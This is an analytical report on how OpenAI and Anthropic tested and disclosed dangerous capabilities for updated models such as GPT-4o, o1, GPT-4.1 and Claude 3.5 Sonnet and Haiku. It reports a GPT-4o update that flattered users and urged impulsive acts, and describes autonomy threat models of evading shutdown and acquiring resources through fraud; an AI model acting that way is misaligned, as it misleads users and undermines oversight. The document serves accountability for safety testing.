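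OpenAI did publish a few results for updated versions in another model's card. In the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*, published two days after the January update, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the comparison scores for GPT-4o came from its latest version. That version beat o3-mini in one persuasion test. The hacking scores for older models came from earlier cards. There is therefore a little public evidence on how persuasive an updated GPT-4o was, but none on whether it had become better at hacking.

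The same comparisons show how much a model can change while keeping its name. In one test, the model plays a mathematics tutor told not to give away the answer, and a user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o passed 33% of the time in OpenAI's December 2024 card and 62% in the January 2025 card, while the full o1 model scored 95% in both. OpenAI explained that between the two cards it had trained GPT-4o on the instruction hierarchy, the method it had already used for GPT-4o mini. This change improved safety, but post-training can just as well lower a score.

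### Results from a near-final checkpoint

When OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, it had run all its Preparedness evaluations on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI (2024) argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later changes were incremental post-training improvements in following instructions and formats. OpenAI added this explanation to the system card on 19 December, two weeks after publishing it. By then it had released another version of o1, which the card did not cover.

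Readers had noticed the problem because o1 scored below o1-preview on several tests. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had put o1's name on results from a substantially weaker model, and that this defeated the purpose of the card. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon defended the company, writing that preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities, and that the released o1 was better than the scores suggested. Mowshowitz doubted that o1 deserved a high rating, but thought it might deserve medium in more categories than OpenAI gave it.

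Roon's defence works if the tested version was far enough below the danger level that a small improvement could not close the gap. But the released model was better, and safety test results for a weaker model give less assurance about a stronger one. Scores can change substantially late in post-training. Between the near-final and released versions of o1-preview, OpenAI reported that the score on professional hacking challenges rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, and the score for fixing software faults rose from 28.4% to 41.4%. Better instruction-following may well raise such scores, since a model that garbles the format of a command cannot use its tools. Still, the ratings did not change. OpenAI also had some protection because it had tested a version of o1-preview without safety training, which was already about as good at hacking as the released model.

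By the time of o3-mini, OpenAI relied on this reasoning much less. It reused results only from the red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges, which it determined "remain valid" because o3-mini had received only small post-training improvements since those tests. It ran nearly everything else on the released model. This choice seems sensible because tests with human judges are slow (one of the two needed 3,000 ratings) and nothing in the results suggested that o3-mini was close to a high rating for persuasion.

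The one exception was o3-mini, a small, cheap model and the first that OpenAI rated medium for autonomy. OpenAI cited its performance on SWE-bench Verified. The released version scored 39% with simple public support software, less than the full o1's 48%. A non-final checkpoint that OpenAI did not release scored 61% with the company's internal tools, and this result presumably decided the rating.

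### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" argument

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of it for developers, without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, as saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. The next month, TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI also defended itself by saying GPT-4.1 introduced no new kinds of input or output and no new ways of interacting with the model.

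The point about modalities is a fair reason to skip tests of, say, voice imitation, but it has little to do with hacking or autonomy, where the relevant abilities are in programming. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 21.4 percentage points above GPT-4o. Three months earlier, OpenAI had used the same test to justify a medium rating for autonomy. The scores are not strictly comparable because the supporting software differs, but GPT-4.1's score was at least high enough to make its autonomy rating an open question.

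OpenAI also had not applied "frontier" as a standard in this way before. It published ratings for o1-mini and o3-mini, though both were cheaper companions to a larger model. OpenAI could reply that reasoning models were new and needed closer attention, and that GPT-4.1 was clearly not its best model, since it released the stronger o3 two days later. A medium rating would not have blocked the launch anyway. The missing card seems unlikely to have put anyone in danger, but buyers of GPT-4.1 had no rating to look up and no argument about which tested model was supposed to cover it.

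When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on 14 May, it wrote in its release notes that the model had gone through "standard safety evaluations", with results on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat reported scores for resisting jailbreaks and for obeying the right instructions, none of which measures a dangerous capability. GPT-4.1 resisted 96% of jailbreaks written by people but scored only 0.23 on a harder academic benchmark.

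OpenAI was more explicit that June about o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, than it had been about GPT-4.1. It referred readers to o3's system card, saying that the underlying model was the same. That reason is incomplete, because METR had warned in September 2024 that giving the o1 models more computing time to answer could bring out more ability than its tests had found.

### Which updates get severe-risk checks

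OpenAI gave its clearest account of how it tests updates after one went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Sycophancy is a fault of behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, so testing whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon would not have caught it, and the episode is not evidence that the update had dangerous abilities.

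OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks for a new version: automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety tests focused mostly on harm from malicious users, and a trial with a small share of customers. OpenAI checks for severe harms, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, only "for potentially frontier models". It reserves red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and it publishes system cards for "big new launches".

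By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness. This suggests that OpenAI did not check these updates for severe risks, although it did not say so outright. That would explain why there was nothing to publish about them.

Under this procedure, someone has to decide whether a model is potentially at the frontier before the severe-risk tests begin. The April update shows that OpenAI could misjudge how much a new version had changed, since it had expected a fairly subtle update. Several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have done harm in combination. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because customers in the trial liked it. Something similar happened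 in June. After automated monitoring found more flagged content, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers.

Abilities are probably easier to track than personality. OpenAI ran mathematics and coding tests on its updates, which would have detected a large general improvement but might have missed a narrower one, such as in troubleshooting virus experiments.

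OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release and to explain the known limitations of each update, but it did not promise to extend severe-risk checks or system cards to updates.

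## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its October 2024 upgrade: tested, but reported in words

Anthropic did more with its updates than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It tested both 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous capabilities before release, and on each launch day it published an account of what it had tested. But it gave the results in a few sentences, without any scores.

### The June model

Anthropic sold the Claude 3 family in three tiers, with Opus at the top, Sonnet in the middle and Haiku as the smallest and cheapest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, was a middle-tier model, but it beat Claude 3 Opus while running faster and costing less. It scored 59.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50.4% for Opus. It solved 64% of the problems on Anthropic's internal coding test, in which a model has to fix bugs and add features in open-source software,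 compared with 38% for Opus.

Anthropic extended the model card it had published in March instead of writing a new one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family" (*Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, 2024). Readers lost little by this choice, since an addendum can hold anything that a card can. The addendum's safety section takes up one page.

On that page, Anthropic wrote that the model improved on Opus but did not reach the 4x increase in effective compute at which its policy required the full evaluation protocol. Anthropic had previously run that protocol on Opus. It did not estimate how far below 4x the new model was or mention that its policy also required a round of tests every three months.

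Anthropic ran dangerous-capability tests anyway. It explained that it still had a lot to learn about evaluations and that regular testing would improve its methods. It also cited its pledges to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit, which it described as commitments to "targeted testing prior to any major model release". This is a generous reading of the White House pledge that Anthropic signed in July 2023, given its narrow scope. (The link in the addendum leads to the September 2023 text for other companies, under which Claude 3.5 Sonnet would plainly have been in scope.)

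Anthropic tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with automated tests and measured how much it helped non-experts with related tasks. It tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding and exploiting software flaws. It tested autonomy by checking whether the model could write professional-quality code, in tests similar to the internal one for which it published the 64% result.

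Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" for each area in advance. It chose them conservatively, so that a model would cross one before reaching the level that calls for ASL-3 safeguards. If a model crossed one, a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the heads of the evaluations and outside experts would decide whether it needed more intensive testing or stronger protection. This is a sensible design for a model that the policy did not require Anthropic to test in full, because a limited round of tests can lead to a more intensive one.

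Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so Anthropic measured how often the model refused and used in-house techniques to get answers without refusals. It used the results to estimate how a version trained only to be helpful would have scored. Anthropic acknowledged that the estimate might be too low, because a model with safety training may hedge even when it answers.

In three sentences, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Opus in areas relevant to the risks, that the gains were in line with incremental improvements in training and elicitation, and that the model did not exceed the thresholds. Anthropic published neither the scores nor the thresholds, so readers could not tell how large the safety margin was. The company classified the model as ASL-2, "indicating that it does not pose risk of catastrophic harm". That wording is too strong, because tests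 of this kind can show only that competent testers looked for an ability and did not find it, and Anthropic had just conceded that its estimates might be low.

Two outside organisations also examined the model. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with its American counterpart. METR did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. Anthropic's addendum included no findings from either organisation.

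### Exact scores for usefulness, adjectives for risk

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Its *Model Card Addendum*, dated the same day, covers both the upgrade and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a new small model. The table shows the addendum's figures for ordinary benchmarks alongside what the addendum contains on dangerous capabilities.

| Test | June model | October upgrade |
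|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 64% | 78% |
| Simulated customer service, retail | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| Simulated customer service, airline | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| Operating a computer from screenshots (OSWorld) | not given | 14.9%, or 22% with more steps |
| CBRN knowledge and skills | no score | "improved performance", no score |
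| Hacking challenges | no score | better at "certain types", no score |
| Software engineering as a sign of autonomy | no score | "increased proficiency", no score |

Anthropic split the OSWorld result into five kinds of task and gave a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 18.5% for the total. For the risk tests, it did not give the number of questions, the number of participants or the size of any change since June. It also left out the thresholds of concern and the treatment of refusals, which it had at least described in the June addendum.

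The tests covered the same three areas as before, with some additions. For CBRN weapons, Anthropic established new baselines and had people probe the model by hand. The hacking challenges involved breaking into programs, reverse engineering, cryptography, websites and networks. In the autonomy tests, the model had to solve software engineering tasks, such as submitting a change to a codebase that passes the required checks. Anthropic reported that it had improved its threat models, strengthened its elicitation and added new techniques since earlier releases.

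Anthropic found "stronger capabilities across all domains" but judged that the upgrade did not need ASL-3 safeguards "in any domain". That judgement means more in some areas than in others, because Anthropic's policy, then a week old, defined a capability threshold for CBRN weapons but none for hacking. The policy listed hacking as an ability that needed more investigation and might one day need stronger safeguards, so there was no fixed level of hacking ability that would have led to a different judgement. For autonomy, the nearest marker was a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards, but ASL-3 would not follow automatically.

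The missing scores matter more because both addenda reported an increase. Each increase narrowed the margin below the danger level, but readers cannot tell by how much. Part of the October increase may have come from better elicitation, in which case the June model was more capable than its tests had suggested. Scores for both versions under the same conditions would have separated the effect of better elicitation from that of the upgrade itself.

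There is a decent argument for keeping some details of weapons tests secret, because publishing the questions or the exact pass mark might tell an attacker which steps are hard. Anthropic kept a list of specific CBRN abilities that would worry it, treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as the AI safety institutes. The argument is much weaker for an overall percentage, and it hardly applies to hacking contests or software engineering, where Anthropic published exact scores on other tests of much the same skills.

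Anthropic did give exact figures for refusals. The upgrade correctly refused 89.2% of the toxic prompts in a standard dataset, down from 96.4% for the June model, and wrongly refused 5.3% of the harmless ones, down from 11.0%. The upgrade was therefore more willing to answer in general, and Anthropic reported that it was also more capable in risky areas. This is only a mild concern, because the dataset consists of toxic chat messages rather than requests for weapons, and Anthropic's testers found that the upgrade gave harmful answers slightly less often overall than the June model.

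### The government institutes' figures for the same upgrade

Anthropic also gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes access to the upgrade before release, and they published a technical report on it in November 2024. The UK institute ran 47 hacking challenges, graded by the skill a person would need. Given ten attempts at each task, the upgrade solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the level of a technically minded non-expert, while the June model solved 82%. On 14 tasks at the level of someone with one to three years in the profession, the upgrade solved 36% and the June model 29%. Because the institute gave the number of tasks, readers can work out that the second gap is a single task and should carry little weight. The US institute ran a separate public set of 40 challenges, on which the upgrade solved 32.5% and the best comparison model solved 35%.

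These figures fit Anthropic's statement that the upgrade had improved at certain kinds of hacking challenge, and they show that the improvement was modest. The institutes also described the tools they gave the model, the bugs they had to fix and why a longer test might find more. However, the UK institute did not publish its biology findings, and the US institute's biology questions concerned ordinary laboratory research rather than weapons. Both institutes warned against treating their results as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. Government testers with limited time still published scores, sample sizes and comparisons with the June model, while Anthropic published none of these for its own tests, although it had or could have had them all.

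### The case for leaving the tests unchanged for computer use

The upgrade added an ability that Anthropic called computer use, in which the model receives screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. In one of Anthropic's examples, it copies details about suppliers from a spreadsheet into a web form and uses another tab to look up whatever is missing. The model was still much worse at this than people. On OSWorld, it scored 14.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task and 22% with a limit of 50 steps and a better prompt, while people score about 72%.

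Anthropic considered whether computer use changed its threat models (its accounts of who might cause severe harm with a model, and how) or the tests based on them, because a new way of acting on the world could make old tests obsolete. It concluded that its existing "threat models or evaluations" were adequate "at this level of capability". It published some of its preliminary reasoning for each area of risk, which readers can check even without the unpublished scores.

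Anthropic argued that computer use was unlikely to add much extreme risk from CBRN weapons unless the model also did well enough on tests of knowledge and skills. If someone lacks the expertise to make a pathogen, a model that can click through websites but also lacks that expertise does not solve the problem. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the results of the knowledge and skills tests. Anthropic had just reported an improvement on those tests but withheld the scores.

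It also assumes that a model's score on those tests does not depend on its tools. The institutes' report contains some evidence against this. In the US institute's tests, the upgrade answered questions about DNA and protein sequences significantly better with access to a programming environment, and slightly better than human experts. The same tools had no clear effect on questions about cloning DNA. The institute expected that more tools, including some with graphical interfaces, would probably raise scores. A model that can operate laboratory software through its windows and menus might therefore do better on a skills test than one limited to text. The upgrade succeeded at 15% to 22% of everyday computer tasks, so the effect in October 2024 was probably small.

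Anthropic argued that computer use did not enable much hacking beyond what existing tools already allowed. This is convincing for skilled attackers, because much of hacking is done through typed commands, which a language model could already issue. The UK institute, for example, ran its challenges with a command line and standard security software. A model that had to find the right button in a screenshot would often be slower at the same work.

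Anthropic granted that computer use might make hacking easier for novices, who could have the model run attack programs through a graphical interface, but argued that people who depend on that much automation "likely lack the additional knowledge to present an extreme threat". That holds only if the model is a poor hacker, since tests of hacking ability are meant to find out whether the model can supply the missing knowledge. This argument too therefore depends on unpublished scores. The institutes' figures support Anthropic's conclusion here, because a model that solved about a third of the tasks at apprentice level was not going to turn a novice into an extreme threat.

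The argument about autonomy is the least complete. Anthropic used software engineering tests as an early sign of dangerous autonomy and said that visual computer use did not seem to be "on the critical path" to that kind of engineering. This is surely right about programming, since the same model fixed 49% of real software faults by working with text but completed only 14.9% of tasks on a screen.

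But engineering is only one part of autonomy. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests were to measure whether a model could gather resources (for instance through fraud), find its way around computer systems and avoid being shut down, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 critique on the forum LessWrong. The ability to use a screen may matter as much as programming for opening accounts, passing identity checks or renting servers through a website. Anthropic's testers listed creating accounts at scale and evading age checks among the possible abuses of computer use, but judged none of them imminent.

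A programming test alone could plausibly give enough warning that a model can survive on its own if the model would have to maintain its own software, because that takes strong programming skill. It is less likely to give enough warning if the model can pay a cloud provider and follow the instructions. Anthropic could have checked for this with a short test of whether the upgrade could, for example, open an account and rent a server through a browser. OpenAI had already included tasks about acquiring resources in its tests of GPT-4o.

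The conclusion was reasonable for this model, mainly because the model was so clumsy at using a screen. Anthropic also limited the conclusion to this model and promised more research into threat models and tests as the ability developed. It set up monitoring and new classifiers to detect misuse, and advised customers to run the model on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and keep a person involved in delicate tasks.

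### "Comprehensive" evaluations that were not the comprehensive assessment

Anthropic wrote that it had run "comprehensive safety evaluations" on the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A page later, it wrote that the upgrade and Claude 3.5 Haiku "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" under that policy. Both statements can be true, but readers need to know the policy to see how.

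In the October policy, "comprehensive assessment" means the formal procedure that ends in a Capability Report and a published summary. In the addendum, "comprehensive" seems to mean only that the tests were broad. If so, Anthropic did more testing than its policy required, and because the testing was voluntary, it did not have to publish a summary.

The wording was still unfortunate. Anthropic had defined the term one week earlier, so a customer who read both documents could easily conclude that the upgrade had been through the formal procedure. The judgement that the model "does not require ASL-3 safeguards at this time" also sounds like the outcome of that procedure. Anthropic had used the phrase "full evaluation protocol" in its June addendum, under the old policy, and repeating it in October left some doubt about which trigger the company had in mind.

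Anthropic did not name the last fully assessed model or publish an estimate of how much effective compute had grown since then. It said the upgrade had the same knowledge cutoff as the June model, April 2024, which suggests that both came from the same pre-trained base. If so, the improvement came from post-training, and the 4x condition was poorly suited to detecting it, because Anthropic defined effective compute as an improvement in a pre-trained model and planned to track it during pre-training. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also interprets the rule as excluding post-training.

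The remaining condition is the six-month one, and applying it requires knowing when the last comprehensive assessment took place. Some of the best evidence on this is a list of Anthropic's own lapses.

### The lapses Anthropic admitted

When it announced the new policy, Anthropic also published the results of its first review of how well it had followed the old one. The summary in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions evaluations that finished three days late. A fuller list on Anthropic's page of policy updates contains four shortfalls:

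- The company completed its "most recent evaluations" three days after the three-month interval had run out. It said that its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with others, which it considered better, without updating the policy. The old wording arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
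- In one area, which it did not name, the tests were not designed to establish the buffer of 6x in effective compute that the old policy called for. Anthropic relied on rough predictions instead, because its methods could not give confident ones.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three days. The missing elicitation is more serious, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make it look less capable than it is. Anthropic called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, but in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team said there had been "significant under-elicitation". The team member added that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would have been unlikely to push it past them.

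That defence is reasonable and may well be correct, but it depends entirely on how far the scores were from the thresholds, which Anthropic left out of both Sonnet addenda. Still, few companies volunteer a list of missing techniques, and without this one outsiders could not have learned about them.

### The six-month clock

Claude 3 Opus was the last model for which Anthropic explicitly reported running the full protocol. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the March 2024 model card, calls that round the "first full test of our evaluation process". Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), dated 20 May, still referred to Opus for the company's most recent evaluations. A month later, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not triggered the protocol. The October upgrade to Sonnet came out more than seven months after Opus, so if Opus was the last model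 to be comprehensively assessed, the six-month interval had passed and a new assessment was due.

Other starting points give a different answer.

| Clock starts with | Date | Time until 22 October 2024 | Six months passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | More than seven months | Yes |
| Anthropic's separate report on the Opus tests | May 2024 | About five months | No |
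| Release of the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Four months and two days | No |
| A later round of tests without published results | Probably after mid-July 2024 | About three months or less | No |

The May date is the weakest of these, since Anthropic had described the Opus tests in March and a report's publication date is poor evidence of when the testing happened.

Only one sentence, on Anthropic's page of policy updates, suggests that the company counted its June tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a comprehensive assessment. The entry for 15 October refers readers interested in Anthropic's "past capability assessments" to its overviews for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describing both models' tests in the same way. But the new policy uses the heading "capability assessment" for both the preliminary check and the comprehensive assessment, so the sentence does not show which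 of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received. If Anthropic did count the June tests as comprehensive, it changed its description of them afterwards.

The three-day delay suggests that Anthropic ran a later round of tests. Until 15 October, its old policy required it to retest its most capable model every three months. If the "most recent evaluations" on its list were those of the June model, which it must have finished by the release on 20 June, the next round would have been due by 20 September. By 15 October the company would have been at least 25 days late again, but it admitted to no such lapse. It had therefore probably completed another round by then, unless it counted the interval differently (it called the old definition ambiguous). The late round may even have been the testing of the upgrade itself.

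Anthropic also mentioned an "internal Capability Report" that disclosed the gaps in elicitation. Under the new policy, a comprehensive assessment produces such a report, so this is another hint that the company had done something close to a comprehensive assessment before releasing the upgrade. Anthropic did not name the model that the report covered.

Anthropic most likely counted from tests in the middle of 2024, whatever it had called them at the time, though outsiders cannot confirm this. If so, the statement that the upgrade did not trigger the full protocol would be correct. The last comprehensive assessment before the upgrade would then be either the June round, whose public results amount to three sentences, or a later round with no published results.

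Even on the least favourable reading, which counts the time from Opus, Anthropic would not clearly have broken a rule by releasing the upgrade when it did. The policy had been in effect for a week, and under it, an assessment should "ideally" finish within about a month of being triggered. On that reading, the fault would be the claim that nothing had triggered an assessment.

The policy's wording on when to test was also loose. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and said that a promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would have been clearer. The member of the stress-testing team replied that the policy already amounted to that. Another commenter pointed out that the old policy implied a deadline for finishing the tests, while the new one set when they should begin. *Anthropic rewrote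 its RSP* accepted six months as adequate for the models of the time, but for models closer to the danger level it wanted tests of the final version before release. Anthropic had run tests on the upgrade before releasing it, so a published date and a named comparison model would have settled most of these questions.

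## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a small model without results of its own

The October 2024 addendum also covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, the next generation of Anthropic's smallest and fastest model. Anthropic gave neither scores nor written descriptions of dangerous-capability results for Haiku, although Haiku had outscored the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on two software engineering tests.

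### What Anthropic wrote about Haiku

In the introduction, Anthropic wrote that "both models underwent extensive safety evaluations", including comprehensive testing for biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. The section on severe risks repeats this claim, but it opens with the evaluations of the upgraded Sonnet and then lists tests of "the model", in the singular. The results and the judgement that ASL-3 safeguards were unnecessary concern only Sonnet. Haiku comes up again only in the closing statement that "these models" had not triggered the full protocol.

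Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), also reports no catastrophic risk findings for Haiku. Anthropic wrote that it had evaluated the upgraded Sonnet for these risks and found ASL-2 still appropriate. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested only Sonnet. METR also did an assessment, but Anthropic did not specify which model it covered.

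ASL-2 applied to every model Anthropic released in 2024, so there was little doubt that it would apply to Haiku, but readers lacked evidence that ASL-2 was enough.

Anthropic published some safety results for Haiku, all about its behaviour. Testers tried to get harmful answers from Haiku and Sonnet in fourteen policy areas and six languages. Haiku did better than its predecessor, Claude 3 Haiku, especially in languages other than English, but like Sonnet it struggled with requests presented as fiction or role-play. It correctly refused 88.0% of the toxic prompts in a standard dataset, the lowest rate of the six Claude models compared. It also wrongly refused the fewest harmless prompts from that dataset, 4.8%. Human raters comparing answers in adversarial conversations preferred Haiku's to the June Sonnet's on harmlessness 43% of the time, also the lowest figure of the six. These gaps are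 small, but readers have more reason to ask what a model can do when it refuses slightly less often.

### Three ways to read the addendum

Anthropic may have run the same tests on Haiku as on Sonnet and left out Haiku's results. This is the most literal reading of the claim about both models. If Haiku scored lower on every test, Anthropic may have thought its results added nothing.

Anthropic may instead have tested Haiku more lightly. Hacking challenges and programming tasks can run automatically, so repeating them on a second model takes little work. The testing for CBRN weapons took more work because part of it needed people. Calling the automated tests alone "comprehensive" would overstate what they covered, but Anthropic used that word loosely elsewhere in the addendum.

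Or Anthropic may have treated Sonnet's results as covering both models, though it never argued that they did. This would explain why the results mention only Sonnet, but it fits badly with the statement that both models were tested.

Timing may also have played a part. Haiku was not yet on sale on 22 October, and the launch post gave its release date as "later this month". Some of its tests could have been unfinished, although the addendum describes them in the past tense.

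Perhaps the best guess is that Anthropic tested Haiku more lightly, which fits both the claim of testing and the lack of results, but neither document settles the question. If Anthropic had scores for Haiku, it could have added them in a line or two. If it relied on Sonnet's, it should have given readers a reason to think Haiku was no more dangerous.

### Why Haiku's size was a weak guide

Haiku's benchmark scores, given here as percentages, show that the smallest model in a family does not necessarily need the least testing.

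| Test | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | June Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Upgraded Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 7.2 | 22.2 | 33.4 | 40.6 | 49.0 |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 17 | 38 | 64 | 74 | 78 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 38.9 | 60.1 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 78.3 |
| Simulated customer service, retail | 18.2 | 45.1 | 62.6 | 51.0 | 69.2 |
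| Simulated customer service, airline | 16.0 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 22.8 | 46.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 33.3 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 41.6 | 65.0 |

On both programming tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored nearly twice as high as Opus, the larger model that Anthropic had put through its full evaluation protocol. On the internal test, it came within four points of the upgraded Sonnet. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but it said Claude 3.5 Haiku ran at a similar speed to Claude 3 Haiku, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better training rather than a much bigger model.

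Anthropic used programming ability as an early sign of dangerous autonomy. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and edits the code until it submits a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. Anthropic's autonomy tests included nearly the same exercise. By Anthropic's chosen measure, Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to the danger level than two larger models the company had already tested for severe risks.

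Claude 3.5 Haiku was still probably some way below Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint, which is based on software tasks of two to eight hours. Anthropic later tested for this checkpoint with the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified and set the mark at 50%. Haiku solved 40.6% of the full set, including the easy problems, so it would almost certainly have done worse on the hard ones. Readers can therefore infer a fairly reassuring result on autonomy from a benchmark score that Anthropic published to advertise the model. They can't do the same for hacking, because Anthropic published no hacking score for either new model.

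### The case for relying on Sonnet's results

Haiku scored below the upgraded Sonnet on every capability benchmark for which the addendum reports both results. If it was also less capable in every area of risk, Anthropic's judgement that ASL-2 was enough for Sonnet would hold for Haiku too. This is a better case than OpenAI made for GPT-4o mini, because Anthropic published many side-by-side comparisons of Haiku and Sonnet.

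The case for relying on another model's results is strongest for CBRN weapons, where scientific knowledge matters most. Haiku scored 41.6% on the graduate-level science questions, 23 points below the upgraded Sonnet and almost 9 below Opus. That was barely above GPT-4o mini's 40.2%. Even Opus's results would probably have been enough to cover Haiku in this area, but they clearly would not have been for autonomy, where only the upgraded Sonnet was a suitable comparison.

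The customer-service tests also suggest that Haiku's programming skill did not carry over to all multi-step work. In the airline version, where a model has to follow a company's rules over a long exchange, Haiku succeeded less often than Opus. Haiku launched as a text-only model, so it could not operate a computer from screenshots, though Anthropic planned to add image input later.

Anthropic did not publish a direct comparison of Haiku and the upgraded Sonnet in the areas of risk. General benchmarks are an uncertain guide to hacking in particular, as the mixed results for o1-mini and o1-preview had shown a month earlier. Haiku was far behind the upgraded Sonnet in most other respects, so it would be surprising if it had been better at hacking, but Anthropic could have ruled this out by publishing both models' scores on one hacking test.

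### Claude Haiku 4.5: automated tests, with scores

Anthropic documented its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, much more fully. The model came out in October 2025 with its own system card, which has a section on severe risks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, it coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which had been state of the art five months earlier, at a third of the cost.

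According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company used a lighter procedure for Haiku 4.5 because it belonged to "a smaller class of model". Anthropic ran what it called rule-out evaluations, meant only to confirm that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It used automated tests and skipped human uplift trials, expert red-teaming and other work that needs human participants. It also gave low priority to tests on which models already scored near the maximum. Government partners did not test the model before release, because Anthropic did not consider it a frontier model.

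Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 mainly with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2. The table gives most of the scores.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Questions on DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Questions on scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
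| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges, solved in up to 30 attempts | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Another test measured whether the model could get around the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 both got the top score on three of the five criteria. Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 on the fourth (0.94 to 0.84) and scored 0.5 on the fifth, slightly above earlier models but not reliably enough to pass. Anthropic also ran its tests for the next level, ASL-4, and reported that Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse than Sonnet 4 on all of them, but didn't give the scores.

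Anthropic tested several snapshots, including some trained only to be helpful, and published the results of the one that scored highest on most tests. It also tested the released snapshot and found no statistically significant difference between the two. This avoids the problem with OpenAI's o1 system card, which reported scores from a weaker version than the one released.

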